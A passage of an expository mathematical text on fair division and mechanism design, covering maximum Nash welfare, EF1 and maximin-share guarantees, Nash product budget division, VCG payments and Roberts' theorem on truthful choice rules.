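In the early 1990s, Czechoslovakia ran something close to a market with equal incomes to privatise 1,491 state-owned firms. Cole and colleagues report that any eligible citizen could buy 1,000 vouchers for about $35 and bid them for shares, and that over 90% took part. The government wanted to spread ownership fairly and to find market prices for the firms. Cole and colleagues think the proportionally fair allocation would have suited both aims, since it comes with prices.

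### Indivisible goods

Envy-freeness can be impossible when goods are indivisible. If two heirs want the same piano, the one who doesn't get it will envy the other. The usual fallback is envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), which only requires that removing some single good from an envied bundle would end the envy.

EF1 on its own is easy to achieve. If the agents take turns to pick their favourite remaining good, anyone who envies an earlier picker would stop if that agent lost her first pick. However, taking turns gives everyone about the same number of goods, and two agents might both gain by trading one good for several. Caragiannis and colleagues explain that several natural ways to get both EF1 and Pareto optimality fail. Maximising the sum or the minimum can violate EF1, and maximising either among the EF1 allocations can violate Pareto optimality. They also tried solving the divisible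 problem and then rounding, so that each good goes to one of the agents who had a share of it, but in one example every possible rounding violates EF1.

Maximising the product over the indivisible allocations achieves both Pareto optimality and EF1. Pareto optimality follows immediately if the largest product is positive, because making one agent better off and nobody worse off would raise the product. Caragiannis and colleagues prove EF1 by showing that if it failed, moving some good from one agent to another would raise the product.

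Let $A_i$ be agent $i$'s bundle, and suppose that she would still envy agent $j$ after the removal of any one good from $A_j$. Consider what proportion of the bundle $A_j$ each good in it makes up, first in agent $i$'s eyes and then in agent $j$'s. Both sets of proportions add up to 1. So there must be some good $g$, with a positive value to agent $i$, that makes up no larger a proportion of the bundle for $j$ than for $i$:

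$$\frac{v_j(g)}{v_j(A_j)} \;\le\; \frac{v_i(g)}{v_i(A_j)} \;<\; \frac{v_i(g)}{v_i(A_i) + v_i(g)}.$$

The second inequality holds because agent $i$ would still envy $j$ without $g$, which means that $v_i(A_i) < v_i(A_j) - v_i(g)$. Now move $g$ from $j$ to $i$. This multiplies the product by

$$\Big(1 - \frac{v_j(g)}{v_j(A_j)}\Big)\Big(1 + \frac{v_i(g)}{v_i(A_i)}\Big),$$

and a little algebra shows that this is more than 1 exactly when the first fraction in the chain above is smaller than the last. The product would therefore rise, which is impossible if it was already as large as it could be.

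If every allocation has a product of zero, the usual fix is to choose one that gives positive values to as many agents as possible. EF1 still holds. Suppose that an agent who gets nothing would still envy $j$ after one good that $j$ values is removed from $j$'s bundle. Then $j$ could keep that good and give the agent another one that the agent values. One more agent would then have a positive value, which contradicts the choice of allocation.

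Before Spliddit switched to maximising the product in 2016, its algorithm could give odd results. Caragiannis and colleagues quote an email from a user who had to divide more than 30 pieces of furniture with his brothers. He had tried the demo with three people and five goods, each worth 200 points to everyone, and it gave three goods to one person and one to each of the others. The old algorithm found the strongest achievable of three fairness properties and then maximised the sum of valuations, but every allocation in this example has the same sum, so that step did not rule out the uneven split. The product is larger if two people get two goods each and the third gets one, since in units of 200 points $2 \cdot 2 \cdot 1 = 4$ and $3 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 = 3$.

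### The maximin share

EF1 can be a weak promise when one good is worth much more than the rest. Another test is the agent's *maximin share*. This is the most that she could be sure of getting if she divided the goods into $n$ bundles herself and then received the worst one. No method can always give everyone her full maximin share. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that maximising the product gives each agent at least the fraction

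$$\frac{2}{1 + \sqrt{4n - 3}}$$

of it. That is about 62% with two agents, 50% with three and 25% with thirteen.

No better fraction is possible for this rule. To see why with three agents, suppose the goods are a desk, two paintings and two frames. Agent 1 values the desk at 1, each painting at just under 2 and each frame at just under $\frac{1}{2}$. Agent 2 wants only the first painting, at 2, and its frame, at 1, and agent 3 wants only the second painting and its frame, at the same values. The product is largest if agents 2 and 3 each get the painting and frame they want, which leaves agent 1 with the desk. But agent 1 could have divided the goods into one painting, the other painting, and the desk with both frames, each worth nearly 2 to her. Giving her one of the paintings would nearly triple her value but cut another agent's value from 3 to 1, so the product would fall slightly.

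Such cases seem to be rare. In 1,281 real divisions on Spliddit, with about three participants on average, maximising the product gave everyone her full maximin share more than 95% of the time and never gave anyone less than three quarters of it. The worst case is more worrying with many agents, and algorithms designed to guarantee a fraction of the maximin share do better. *When Maximum Nash Welfare Becomes Strongly Fair* (Lin, Wu and Zhou, 2025) cites a recent one that guarantees $7/9$ for any number of agents.

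### Is the product the only measure that works?

Suksompong (2022) notes in *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* that the procedure in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* also guarantees EF1 and Pareto optimality, with a better running time than maximising the product. But that procedure is more complicated and doesn't maximise a simple measure of welfare. Could we keep the simplicity and replace the logarithm with some other function?

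Suppose there are 100 identical goods, and agent 1 values each at 1 while agent 2 values each at 4. The rule that maximises $\sqrt{v_1} + \sqrt{v_2}$ gives 20 goods to agent 1 and 80 to agent 2, so we would have to remove 60 goods from agent 2's bundle to end agent 1's envy. Maximising the minimum valuation does the reverse, giving 80 goods to agent 1 and 20 to agent 2. If the agents get $m_1$ and $m_2$ goods, the product is $m_1 \cdot 4m_2$, which is largest when each agent gets 50.

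Suksompong proved that every function except the logarithm has this kind of problem. Suppose that maximising $f(v_1) + f(v_2)$ always gives an EF1 allocation. Let there be $2k$ ordinary goods, each worth $y$ to agent 1 and $z$ to agent 2, and one odd good, which is worth nothing to agent 1 and slightly less than $z$ to agent 2. The odd good must go to agent 2. EF1 then requires an even split of the ordinary goods, because whoever had fewer would envy the other by more than one good. So moving an ordinary good from agent 2 to agent 1 must not raise the sum. As the value of the odd good approaches $z$, this condition becomes

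$$f\big((k+1)y\big) - f(ky) \;\le\; f\big((k+1)z\big) - f(kz).$$

Since $y$ and $z$ were arbitrary, the reverse inequality also holds. Going from $k$ goods to $k+1$ therefore adds the same amount to $f$ whatever each good is worth. A differentiable function with this property for every $k$ is a logarithm, up to a positive factor and an added constant.

In *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare*, Yuen and Suksompong (2023) removed the assumption that the welfare measure is a sum. They allowed any function of the agents' values that is continuous and strictly increasing when all values are positive, and again found that only the product always leads to EF1.

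*Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) shows that, for any fixed $k$, no other measure can guarantee envy-freeness up to $k$ goods, which means that nobody's envy exceeds $k$ goods. No other measure can guarantee even proportionality up to $k$ goods, a weaker condition that only requires that each agent would have at least $1/n$ of her total value if she received $k$ more goods.

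The proof uses identical goods. Choose any positive values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a large number $L$. Let there be $nL$ goods, and let agent $i$ value each at $x_i/L$, so that an equal share of $L$ goods is worth $x_i$ to her. Proportionality up to $k$ goods means that each agent gets at least $L - k$ goods. When $L$ is very large, $k$ goods hardly matter, and the agents' values are practically $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The rule could have divided the goods in any other way, so its welfare function $F$ must satisfy

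$$F(x_1, \dots, x_n) \ge F(y_1, \dots, y_n) \qquad \text{whenever} \qquad \sum_i \frac{y_i}{x_i} = n.$$

The condition on the right is that the proportional gains and losses from switching to $y$ cancel out, as in the definition of proportional fairness.

Celine, Suksompong and Teh then prove a rescaling lemma: if $F$ has this property, multiplying one agent's value by $T$ and dividing another's by $T$ does not change $F$. The idea is to go from $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(Tx_1, x_2/T)$ in many small steps. Let $s = \ln T$, and in each of $S$ steps multiply the first value by $1 + s/S$ and the second by $1 - s/S$. The proportional changes in each step cancel out, so $F$ never rises. As the number of steps grows,

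$$\Big(1 + \frac{s}{S}\Big)^S \to e^{s} = T, \qquad \Big(1 - \frac{s}{S}\Big)^S \to e^{-s} = \frac{1}{T}.$$

For instance, 100 steps from $(1, 1)$ towards $(2, \frac{1}{2})$ lead to about $(1.995, 0.499)$. By continuity, $F$ is no higher at the destination than at the start. The same argument applies in reverse, so $F$ is equal at both ends. A series of such rescalings can turn any list of positive values into any other list with the same product, so $F$ depends only on the product.

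These theorems favour the product only over other rules that maximise one fixed function of the agents' values, which leaves out methods such as taking turns. They also rely on agents being free to use very different units. In *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules*, Celine and colleagues point out that if the goods are identical and every agent's values must add up to the same total, maximising the sum of any strictly concave function, such as the square root, gives EF1. If the goods differ, the logarithm is again the only function that guarantees EF1 for three or more agents, even with a common total, though some other $p$-means also do so for two agents.

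### The harmonic rule

Whole numbers make more of a difference. Spliddit asks each user to divide 1,000 points between the goods and accepts only integers. For integer valuations, another rule guarantees EF1. It maximises $\sum_i H(v_i)$, where

$$H(x) = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{x}$$

and $H(0) = 0$. To see why it works for identical goods, let each good be worth some integer $a$ to an agent who already has $k$ of them. One more good adds the $a$ terms from $\frac{1}{ka+1}$ to $\frac{1}{ka+a}$. None of these is smaller than $\frac{1}{(k+1)a}$, so together they add at least $\frac{1}{k+1}$. If $k \ge 1$, all of them are smaller than $\frac{1}{ka}$, so together they add less than $\frac{1}{k}$. An agent with fewer goods therefore always gains more from the next one than an agent with more goods, whatever integers they use.

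The guarantee fails if values can be fractions. Suppose there are two identical goods, worth 0.01 each to agent 1 and 1 each to agent 2. Under the standard extension of $H$ to fractions, one good adds $H(0.01) \approx 0.016$ for agent 1, while a second good adds $\frac{1}{2}$ for agent 2. The rule therefore gives both goods to agent 2, and agent 1 would still envy agent 2 if one of them were removed.

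On a site like Spliddit, where fractions never arise, the harmonic rule is a serious alternative to maximising the product. In the earlier example with ten agents and ten goods, the harmonic rule chooses the allocation with a sum of 83, while maximising the product gives a sum of 19. Both allocations are EF1 and Pareto optimal. For large $x$, $H(x)$ is close to $\ln x + 0.577$, so the two rules should differ mainly when an agent would get very little. The harmonic rule will leave one agent with nothing if doing so helps the others enough, and it is not obvious that the product is fairer in such cases.

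### Where the guarantees stop

The EF1 proof assumes additive valuations, under which a good is worth the same to an agent whatever else she has. But a second sofa is usually worth less than the first, and a left shoe is worth little without the right one. Caragiannis and colleagues show that when goods can complement each other, as shoes do, some problems have no allocation that is both EF1 and Pareto optimal, so no rule can guarantee both.

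An agent's valuation is *submodular* if having more goods never increases the value she gets from adding another. For such valuations, maximising the product can violate EF1, but it still guarantees a weaker property. For any agents $i$ and $j$, some good can be removed from $j$'s bundle so that adding the rest to $i$'s bundle would increase $i$'s value by no more than her current bundle is worth to her. For additive valuations, this property is equivalent to EF1.

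Even with additive valuations, maximising the product can leave a lot of envy that EF1 allows. Suppose two heirs each value a piano at 10. The first also values a clock at 1 and a mirror at 0.05, and the second values the mirror at 1 and the clock at 0.05. The product is largest, at 11, when one heir gets the piano and the smaller item she prefers, and the other gets the remaining item. Say the first heir gets the piano and the clock. The second heir would not envy her if the piano were removed, so the allocation is EF1. But it seems unfair that the first heir gets the clock as well. Giving one heir the piano and the other both smaller items would be fairer, though the product is only 10.5.

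*Envy-freeness up to any good*, or EFX, rules this out by requiring the envy to end whichever good we remove, even the least valuable one. After we remove the clock, the second heir still values the other bundle at 10, ten times as much as her own. Lin and colleagues give a similar example with three different values and show that this factor can be arbitrarily large.

If every agent values every good at one of the same two numbers, any allocation with the largest product is EFX. Lin and colleagues prove that if each agent has her own pair of numbers, she values her bundle in such an allocation at no less than two thirds of what remains of any other agent's bundle after any one good is removed. They also found that maximising any other $p$-mean does not guarantee any fixed fraction, even when all agents share the same two numbers. It is still unknown whether an EFX allocation always exists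 for additive valuations.

### Shared budgets

A town that divides its budget between projects faces a different problem, because everyone shares the result. Suppose each voter approves some of the projects, and her valuation is the share of the budget that goes to those projects. The *Nash product rule* chooses the division of the budget that maximises the product of these valuations.

In Moulin's example of the shared radio, maximising the product gave each station time in proportion to its fans. The same happens with three voters who approve $\{a\}$, $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$. If $a$ gets a share $p$ and $b$ gets the rest, the product is $p^2(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = \frac{2}{3}$. Maximising the sum would give $a$ the whole share.

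In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) prove two stronger guarantees for the Nash product rule. The first, *average fair share*, applies to any group whose members all approve at least one common project. If the group makes up 30% of the voters, its members' average valuation must be at least 30%. The second is that the division is in the *core*. Suppose each of $n$ voters controls $1/n$ of the budget. The division is in the core if no group could withdraw its members' shares and spend them so that no member is worse off and some member is better off.

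Both follow from the inequality for proportional fairness, which holds here because each valuation is a linear function of the shares. Let $u_i^*$ be voter $i$'s valuation of the division that the rule chooses. For average fair share, compare it with spending everything on a project that the whole group $S$ approves. Every member would then have a valuation of 1, so

$$\sum_{i \in S} \frac{1}{u_i^*} \le n, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{|S|}{\sum_{i \in S} 1/u_i^*} \ge \frac{|S|}{n}.$$

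The left side of the second inequality is the harmonic mean of the group's valuations. The ordinary average is never smaller than the harmonic mean, so the average is also at least $|S|/n$.

For the core, suppose that a group $S$ could do better with its own part of the budget. Then there is some way $q$ to divide a whole budget for which $\frac{|S|}{n}u_i(q) \ge u_i^*$ for every member, with a strict inequality for at least one of them. Dividing by $u_i^*$ and adding up gives

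$$\sum_{i \in S} \frac{u_i(q)}{u_i^*} > |S| \cdot \frac{n}{|S|} = n,$$

which contradicts the inequality for proportional fairness.

Average fair share can leave only one possible outcome. In an example adapted from Aziz and colleagues, five voters approve $\{a,b\}$, $\{a,c\}$, $\{b,d\}$, $\{c,d\}$ and $\{d\}$. The first two voters both approve $a$, so their valuations must add up to at least $2 \cdot \frac{2}{5} = \frac{4}{5}$. The other three all approve $d$, so theirs must add up to at least $3 \cdot \frac{3}{5} = \frac{9}{5}$. The five valuations always add up to 2 plus the share of $d$, so $d$ must get at least $\frac{3}{5}$. That leaves at most $\frac{2}{5}$ for the other options, and the first two voters can reach $\frac{4}{5}$ only if $a$ gets the full $\frac{2}{5}$.

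Average fair share doesn't imply membership of the core. With voters $\{a\}$, $\{a,b\}$, $\{b\}$ and $\{c\}$, spending 35% on $a$, 35% on $b$ and 30% on $c$ satisfies average fair share. But the first three voters control 75% of the budget, and they would all gain by withdrawing it and spending 37.5% on each of $a$ and $b$. The Nash product rule spends those amounts on $a$ and $b$, and the remaining 25% on $c$. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, report that no commonly studied rule other than the Nash product rule satisfies average fair share.

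The product is again special among rules that maximise a sum $\sum_i f(u_i)$, because only the product guarantees each group of voters its share of the budget. Suppose that several groups each approve only their own project, and that a group with a fraction $x$ of the voters must get at least a fraction $x$ of the budget for its project. Since the fractions add up to 1, each project gets exactly its group's fraction. If this division maximises the sum, moving a little money from one project to another must leave the sum unchanged to first order, so $x f'(x)$ must be the same for every group. With three or more groups, $x$ can vary freely, so $f$ must be a logarithm. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) credits this result to Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2002).

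Brandl and colleagues study budgets that come from the voters' own contributions. Their example is an Italian programme that lets taxpayers send 0.5% of their income tax to an organisation of their choice. In 2017, more than 10 million people directed over 300 million euros. Each could name only one organisation, although many would presumably have been happy with several. If taxpayers listed every organisation they approve of, maximising the sum would send all the money to the most popular one, and people who disapprove of it would have no reason to take part.

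The Nash product rule, with the contributions as exponents, avoids this. Brandl and colleagues prove that we can always divide its spending so that each person's contribution goes only to projects she approves. She splits her money in proportion to how much of her valuation comes from each project. In the example with voters $\{a\}$, $\{a,b\}$, $\{b\}$ and $\{c\}$, the second voter gives half of her quarter to $a$ and half to $b$. Adding the first voter's quarter gives the 37.5% for $a$.

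We can also read these contributions as prices. Suppose voter $i$ pays $1/(n u_i^*)$ for each unit of spending on a project that she approves, and nothing for spending on the others. For any project that receives money, the voters' prices add up to 1. A division with valuation $u_i$ costs her $u_i/(n u_i^*)$, so with a budget of $1/n$ she can afford nothing better than $u_i^*$. Every voter would therefore choose the same division. Economists call this a *Lindahl equilibrium*, the counterpart for shared goods of the equilibrium from equal incomes.

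The core guarantee depends on knowing the voters' valuations. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) points out that no rule can guarantee the core if voters only rank the projects, because different valuations can produce the same ranking. The valuations voters report also have to be true. Brandl and colleagues show that if someone contributes an extra euro, spending on the projects she approves rises by at least a euro, so nobody has a reason to hold money back. But a contributor may still gain by pretending to dislike a popular project that others will fund anyway.

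## Which choice rules can payments make truthful?

A contributor can gain by pretending to dislike a popular project because the lie carries no penalty. Charging people for the outcomes they bring about can discourage such lies, but fixed payments can make only some choice rules truthful.

### A price for every outcome

In a truthful mechanism, when the other agents' reports are fixed, every outcome $a$ that agent $i$ can bring about by varying her own report has a price $p_a$. This price may depend on the others' reports but not on hers, and the rule always chooses, from these outcomes, one that maximises $v_i(a) - p_a$. Dobzinski and Nisan (2010), in *Multi-Unit Auctions*, call this the *taxation principle*. In the second-price auction, for example, an agent pays the highest rival bid if she wins and nothing if she loses.

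The proof starts with payments. If two reports led to the same outcome at different payments, an agent whose true valuation matched the report with the higher payment would submit the other one. If the rule chose anything but the best outcome on her list, she would submit whatever report leads to the best one. Conversely, an agent who always gets the best outcome on a list she cannot influence has no reason to lie.

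Now suppose that agent $i$ changes her report from $v_i$ to $v_i'$ and the choice moves from $a$ to $b$. At the same prices, $a$ was best for $v_i$ and $b$ is best for $v_i'$, so

$$v_i'(b) - v_i'(a) \;\ge\; p_b - p_a \;\ge\; v_i(b) - v_i(a).$$

Her value for $b$ minus her value for $a$ therefore cannot have fallen. This condition is *weak monotonicity*, and we can use it to rule out a choice rule without looking for payments.

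Payments cannot make the rule that maximises the minimum valuation truthful, even with two agents and two outcomes. Suppose agent 2 values $a$ at 5 and $b$ at 3. If agent 1 reports 4 for $a$ and 10 for $b$, the minimum is 4 under $a$ and 3 under $b$, so the rule chooses $a$. If she reports 1 and 6, the minimum is 1 under $a$ and 3 under $b$, so the rule chooses $b$, although her value for $b$ minus her value for $a$ has fallen from 6 to 5. For truthful reporting to be optimal in both cases, her payment under $b$ would have to exceed her payment under $a$ by at least 6 and at most 5, which is impossible. Maximising the product can also switch to $b$ when this difference falls, so payments cannot make it truthful either.

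Weak monotonicity does not always guarantee that payments can make a rule truthful. Suppose that an agent's values for $a$, $b$ and $c$ can only be $(1,2,0)$, $(0,1,2)$ or $(2,0,1)$, and that the rule always chooses the outcome she reports as worth 1. When her report changes from any one of these to another, her reported value for the new choice minus that for the old one stays the same, so weak monotonicity holds. But whatever her true values are, she could get an outcome worth 2 by misreporting them. To deter this, $b$ would have to cost at least 1 more than $a$, $c$ at least 1 more than $b$, and $a$ at least 1 more than $c$, which is impossible.

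This problem cannot arise if the possible valuations form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two possible valuations is also possible. Nisan reports that weak monotonicity then guarantees that suitable payments exist. *Weak Monotonicity Characterizes Deterministic Dominant Strategy Implementation* (Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues, 2006) studies the condition for agents whose valuations consist of many separate numbers.

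### Paying for the loss to others

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism makes the largest sum truthful by charging each agent for the loss she causes to everybody else. Suppose that three neighbours are choosing between a pool, a library and a park:

| | Pool | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Agent 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Sum | 11 | 13 | 12 |

The library has the largest sum. Without agent 1, the other two would choose the park, which is worth 12 to them together. The library is worth 9 to them, so agent 1 pays $12 - 9 = 3$. By the same calculation, agent 2 pays $11 - 7 = 4$. Agent 3 pays nothing, because the other two would choose the library anyway.

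Agent 1's price list is 10 for the pool, 3 for the library and 0 for the park. After payment, these outcomes are worth $-1$, 1 and 0 to her, so the library is also the best outcome for her. If she exaggerated her value for the pool enough to get it, she would pay 10 for a pool worth 9 to her.

In general, the price of outcome $a$ for agent $i$ is

$$p_i(a) = \max_b \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(b) - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(a),$$

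and subtracting this from her value gives

$$v_i(a) - p_i(a) = \sum_j v_j(a) - \max_b \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(b).$$

The last term does not depend on her report. She therefore does best when the outcome maximises the sum of her true valuation and the others' reported valuations, and an honest report produces that outcome.

We could replace the last term with any function of the others' reports without affecting her incentives. With the term used here, nobody receives money, and no honest agent ends up with a loss if valuations are non-negative. Nisan proves that this is the only freedom in the payments if the set of possible valuations is connected, meaning it has no separate pieces.

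Suppose a bridge costs 10 and two citizens each value it at 8. The bridge is worth building, and each citizen pays the part of the cost that the other's value does not cover. That is 2 each, so the payments raise only 4. Because the payments are essentially unique, no truthful mechanism that builds the bridge exactly when it is worth more than it costs can always recover the cost without leaving some citizen with a loss.

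### Weights and constants

The same method works for every affine maximiser. Such a rule chooses an outcome that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i v_i(a) + c_a,$$

where the weights $w_i$ and the constants $c_a$ do not depend on the reports. The rule may also exclude some outcomes from the start. Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky (2012), in *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains*, suggest that the constants can represent interests which the agents' own valuations leave out, such as the welfare of future generations.

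For an agent with a positive weight, set the price of outcome $a$ at

$$p_i(a) = h_i - \frac{1}{w_i}\Big(\sum_{j \ne i} w_j v_j(a) + c_a\Big),$$

where $h_i$ may depend on the others' reports but not on hers. Then

$$w_i\big(v_i(a) - p_i(a)\big) = \sum_j w_j v_j(a) + c_a - w_i h_i.$$

The right side is what the rule maximises, minus a number that she cannot influence. Honesty is again her best policy.

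If agent 3's values count double in the neighbours' decision, the totals become 13 for the pool, 16 for the library and 19 for the park, so the rule now chooses the park. The other two agents get 5 from the park instead of the 10 they would have got from the library. Agent 3 pays half of this loss, because her weight is 2. If the park also costs 4 more to build than the alternatives, we can add the constant $-4$ to its total, and the library wins 16 to 15.

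### Roberts' theorem

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that fixed payments cannot in general make any other rules truthful. Mishra and Sen (2018) give the exact conditions in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*. The set of outcomes is finite and has at least three members, the rule is deterministic and chooses each outcome for some reports, and each agent may assign any real numbers to the outcomes. If payments can make such a rule truthful, it is an affine maximiser with weights $w_i \ge 0$ that are not all zero.

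The theorem also holds if agents' values for the outcomes must be non-negative but are otherwise unrestricted. Adding the same amount to all of an agent's values leaves the differences between them unchanged, and her preferences at given prices depend only on those differences.

Roberts also stated the converse, that payments can make every affine maximiser truthful, but Carbajal and colleagues found that this can fail when some agents have zero weight. For example, a rule might choose agent 1's favourite outcome and break ties by picking the one that agent 2 likes least. This rule is an affine maximiser with weights 1 and 0, but no payments can stop agent 2 from lying when there is a tie. The converse holds if the method of breaking ties is itself truthful.

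### Why a weighted sum?

*Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem* (Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan, 2009) simplifies the original argument. The main idea is clearest for a rule that treats all outcomes alike and therefore has no constants.

If the rule chooses $a$, and every agent's value for $a$ then rises relative to her value for every other outcome, the rule must still choose $a$. This property, called *positive association of differences*, follows from weak monotonicity by changing the reports one agent at a time. An agent's change can move the choice from $a$ to $b$ only if her value for $b$ minus her value for $a$ does not fall, and here that difference falls for every $b$ other than $a$.

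For two outcomes $a$ and $b$, let $\delta_i = v_i(a) - v_i(b)$, and call $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n)$ the lead of $a$ over $b$. Apart from ties, the choice between $a$ and $b$ can depend only on this lead. Suppose the rule chose $a$ for one set of reports and $b$ for another in which every agent's $\delta_i$ was larger. We can construct a third set of reports with leads in between and very low values for every other outcome. Compared with the reports that led to $a$, outcome $a$ has gained on all the others, so the rule must choose $a$. But $b$ has also gained on all the others compared with the reports that led to $b$, so the rule must choose $b$, which is a contradiction.

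Let $C$ be the set of winning leads, which is the same for every pair of outcomes because the rule treats outcomes alike. Suppose $a$ has a winning lead $\delta$ over $b$, $b$ has a winning lead $\varepsilon$ over $c$, and any other outcomes have very low values. The rule cannot choose $b$ or $c$, so it chooses $a$, whose lead over $c$ is $\delta + \varepsilon$. The sum of two winning leads is therefore also a winning lead.

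Halving a winning lead also gives a winning lead. If $\delta/2$ were a losing lead, $-\delta/2$ would be a winning one, and so would twice that, $-\delta$. But $\delta$ and $-\delta$ cannot both be winning leads. Ties need more care, but the midpoint of any two members of $C$ is still in $C$, so $C$ is convex.

The list of zeros is not in $C$, because two outcomes that everyone values equally must tie. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there are weights, not all zero, for which

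$$\sum_i w_i \delta_i \ge 0 \qquad \text{for every } \delta \text{ in } C.$$

None of the weights can be negative, because $C$ contains every lead in which all agents prefer $a$. Substituting $\delta_i = v_i(a) - v_i(b)$ shows that $a$ can beat $b$ only if the weighted sum of valuations for $a$ is at least as large as that for $b$. With two agents, $C$ is the half of the plane on one side of a straight line through the origin. If the rule favours some outcomes, the lines shift away from the origin, and by the argument about adding leads, these shifts must come from a constant assigned to each outcome.

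Mishra and Sen show, by a different route, that a truthful rule that treats outcomes alike must rank lists of values, and that adding the same list to both sides of a comparison cannot change the ranking. Each agent can therefore add a constant to all her values without affecting the choice. In Moulin's framework, this property singles out the sum, while freedom to change each agent's units singles out the product. Fixed payments favour the sum because they let the rule respond only to differences in value.

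### Two outcomes

The argument about adding leads requires a third outcome, because with only two the set of winning leads need not be convex. Majority voting between two outcomes is truthful without payments, but it is not an affine maximiser if every vote counts equally. It chooses $a$ when the lead is $(1, 1, -10)$, $(1, -10, 1)$ or $(-10, 1, 1)$, even though the weighted sum of each lead is negative when the weights are equal.

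Payments can also make more flexible rules truthful. For instance, a rule could choose $a$ whenever $\delta_1^3 + \delta_2 > 0$. If agent 1 prefers $b$ by 2, then agent 2 must prefer $a$ by more than 8 to get it, so we charge agent 2 exactly 8 more for $a$ than for $b$. Carbajal and colleagues show that the same method works for a large class of increasing functions of the differences. Marchant and Mishra prove in *Mechanism design with two alternatives in quasi-linear environments* that, under a mild condition, every truthful rule for two outcomes maximises a generalised form of utility. Truthful rules must still satisfy weak monotonicity, which the rule that maximises the minimum violates even with two outcomes.

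### One number per agent

In a simpler setting, each agent either wins or loses, losing is worth zero to her, and only her value $t$ for winning is private. Nisan shows that payments can then make a rule truthful exactly when raising $t$ never turns a win into a loss. A winner pays her critical value, the lowest $t$ at which she would still have won, and a loser pays nothing.

Suppose either agents 1 and 2 win together, each with a value of 3, or agent 3 wins alone, with a value of 5. The pair has the larger sum, but a rule that maximises the sum of squares chooses agent 3, because $25 > 18$. She would have won with any value above $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.24$, so she pays $\sqrt{18}$. Even the rule that maximises the minimum can be truthful in such settings, because the earlier counterexample depended on an agent who could lower her values for both outcomes at once.

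The same idea works if a report determines how much an agent gets and not just whether she wins. Suppose that an agent with value $t$ per unit receives a quantity $x(t)$, which could also be her probability of winning. The quantity must never fall as $t$ rises, and if an agent with $t = 0$ pays nothing, the payment must be

$$p(t) = t\,x(t) - \int_0^t x(s)\,ds.$$

The integral is the agent's gain after payment. If she reports 6 when her true value is 5, she pays between 5 and 6 for each extra unit she receives, so she gains nothing by overstating her value.

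### Values with an upper limit

Roberts' theorem can also fail when agents have separate values for every outcome but those values are bounded. Mishra and Sen describe an example with two agents, three outcomes and values between 0 and 1. The rule normally chooses the outcome with the largest sum of values, after subtracting 1.5 from the sum for $a$. But if agent 1 prefers $c$ to $b$ by at least 0.5 and agent 2 prefers $b$ to $c$ by at least 0.5, the rule chooses $c$, even if $b$ has the larger sum.

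This rule is truthful with suitable payments, although it is not an affine maximiser. When the exception applies, agent 1 must value $c$ at more than 0.5, so the total for $c$ is more than 0.5, while that for $a$ is always less. Outcome $a$ therefore cannot be chosen, and the rule has the extra freedom that comes with having only two possible outcomes. Mishra and Sen prove that such exceptions disappear if the rule must treat all outcomes alike. Every truthful rule must then maximise a weighted sum, even if each agent's values are limited to an open interval.

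### Auctions

Bidders in an auction usually care only about what they get themselves, so each bidder is indifferent between outcomes that give her the same bundle. This restricts the possible valuations, and Nath and Sen (2015) explain in *Affine Maximizers in Domains with Selfish Valuations* why the usual proof then fails. When two outcomes give a bidder the same bundle, her part of the lead is zero whatever she reports, so the possible leads no longer fill the whole space.

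In one example, three agents divide a single task, and each has an ideal share. Agent 1 takes the share she likes best. If her value for that share is at most some threshold, agent 2 chooses next from what remains, and otherwise agent 3 does. Agent 1 has no reason to lie, because she gets her favourite share and doesn't care who chooses next. Agents 2 and 3 cannot influence the order. The rule is truthful, but it is not an affine maximiser.

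The exception arises because agent 1 can change what the others get without changing her own share. Nath and Sen prove that if no agent can do this, and agents may have any continuous valuation of their own shares, then every truthful rule that can choose every division is an affine maximiser. The first condition always holds with two agents, because each agent's share determines the other's.

Auctions of several different goods are harder to analyse. Nath and Sen report a 2003 result by Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan for *combinatorial auctions*, in which bidders can state a value for each combination of goods. Truthful rules in these auctions must be "almost affine maximisers" if the choice between two outcomes depends only on how much each bidder prefers one to the other. "Almost" means there can be exceptions when some values are small. Without the condition on pairs of outcomes, other truthful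 rules are possible.

Dobzinski and Nisan found some surprising ones for identical items. Their starting point was the ordinary Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction of two items to two bidders, Alice and Bob. If Alice values one item at $v(1)$ and both at $v(2)$, Bob can buy one item for $v(2) - v(1)$ or both for $v(2)$. A *Triage auction* changes these prices in two cases. In its simplest form, it has a single parameter $\theta$ between $\frac{1}{2}$ and 1:

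- If $v(1)$ is less than $(1-\theta)v(2)$, Bob's price for one item drops to $\theta v(2)$.
- If $v(1)$ is at least $\theta v(2)$, both of Bob's prices rise by $v(1)/\theta - v(2)$.

Alice's prices depend on Bob's valuation in the same way. Neither bidder can influence their own prices, so both bid honestly. The hard part of the proof is showing that the two bidders never want more items than there are.

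For example, let $\theta = 0.8$. Alice values one item at 1 and both at 10, while Bob values one item at 8.5 and has no use for a second. In the ordinary auction, Bob would pay 9 for one item, so he buys nothing and Alice gets both. In the Triage auction, Bob's price is 8 and he buys one. Alice faces prices of about 2.1 for one item and 10.6 for both, so she buys nothing. The other item remains unsold, and the sum of the values is 8.5 instead of 10. Dobzinski and Nisan prove that the sum never drops below a fraction $\theta$ of its maximum, so choosing $\theta$ close to 1 makes the loss as small as we like.

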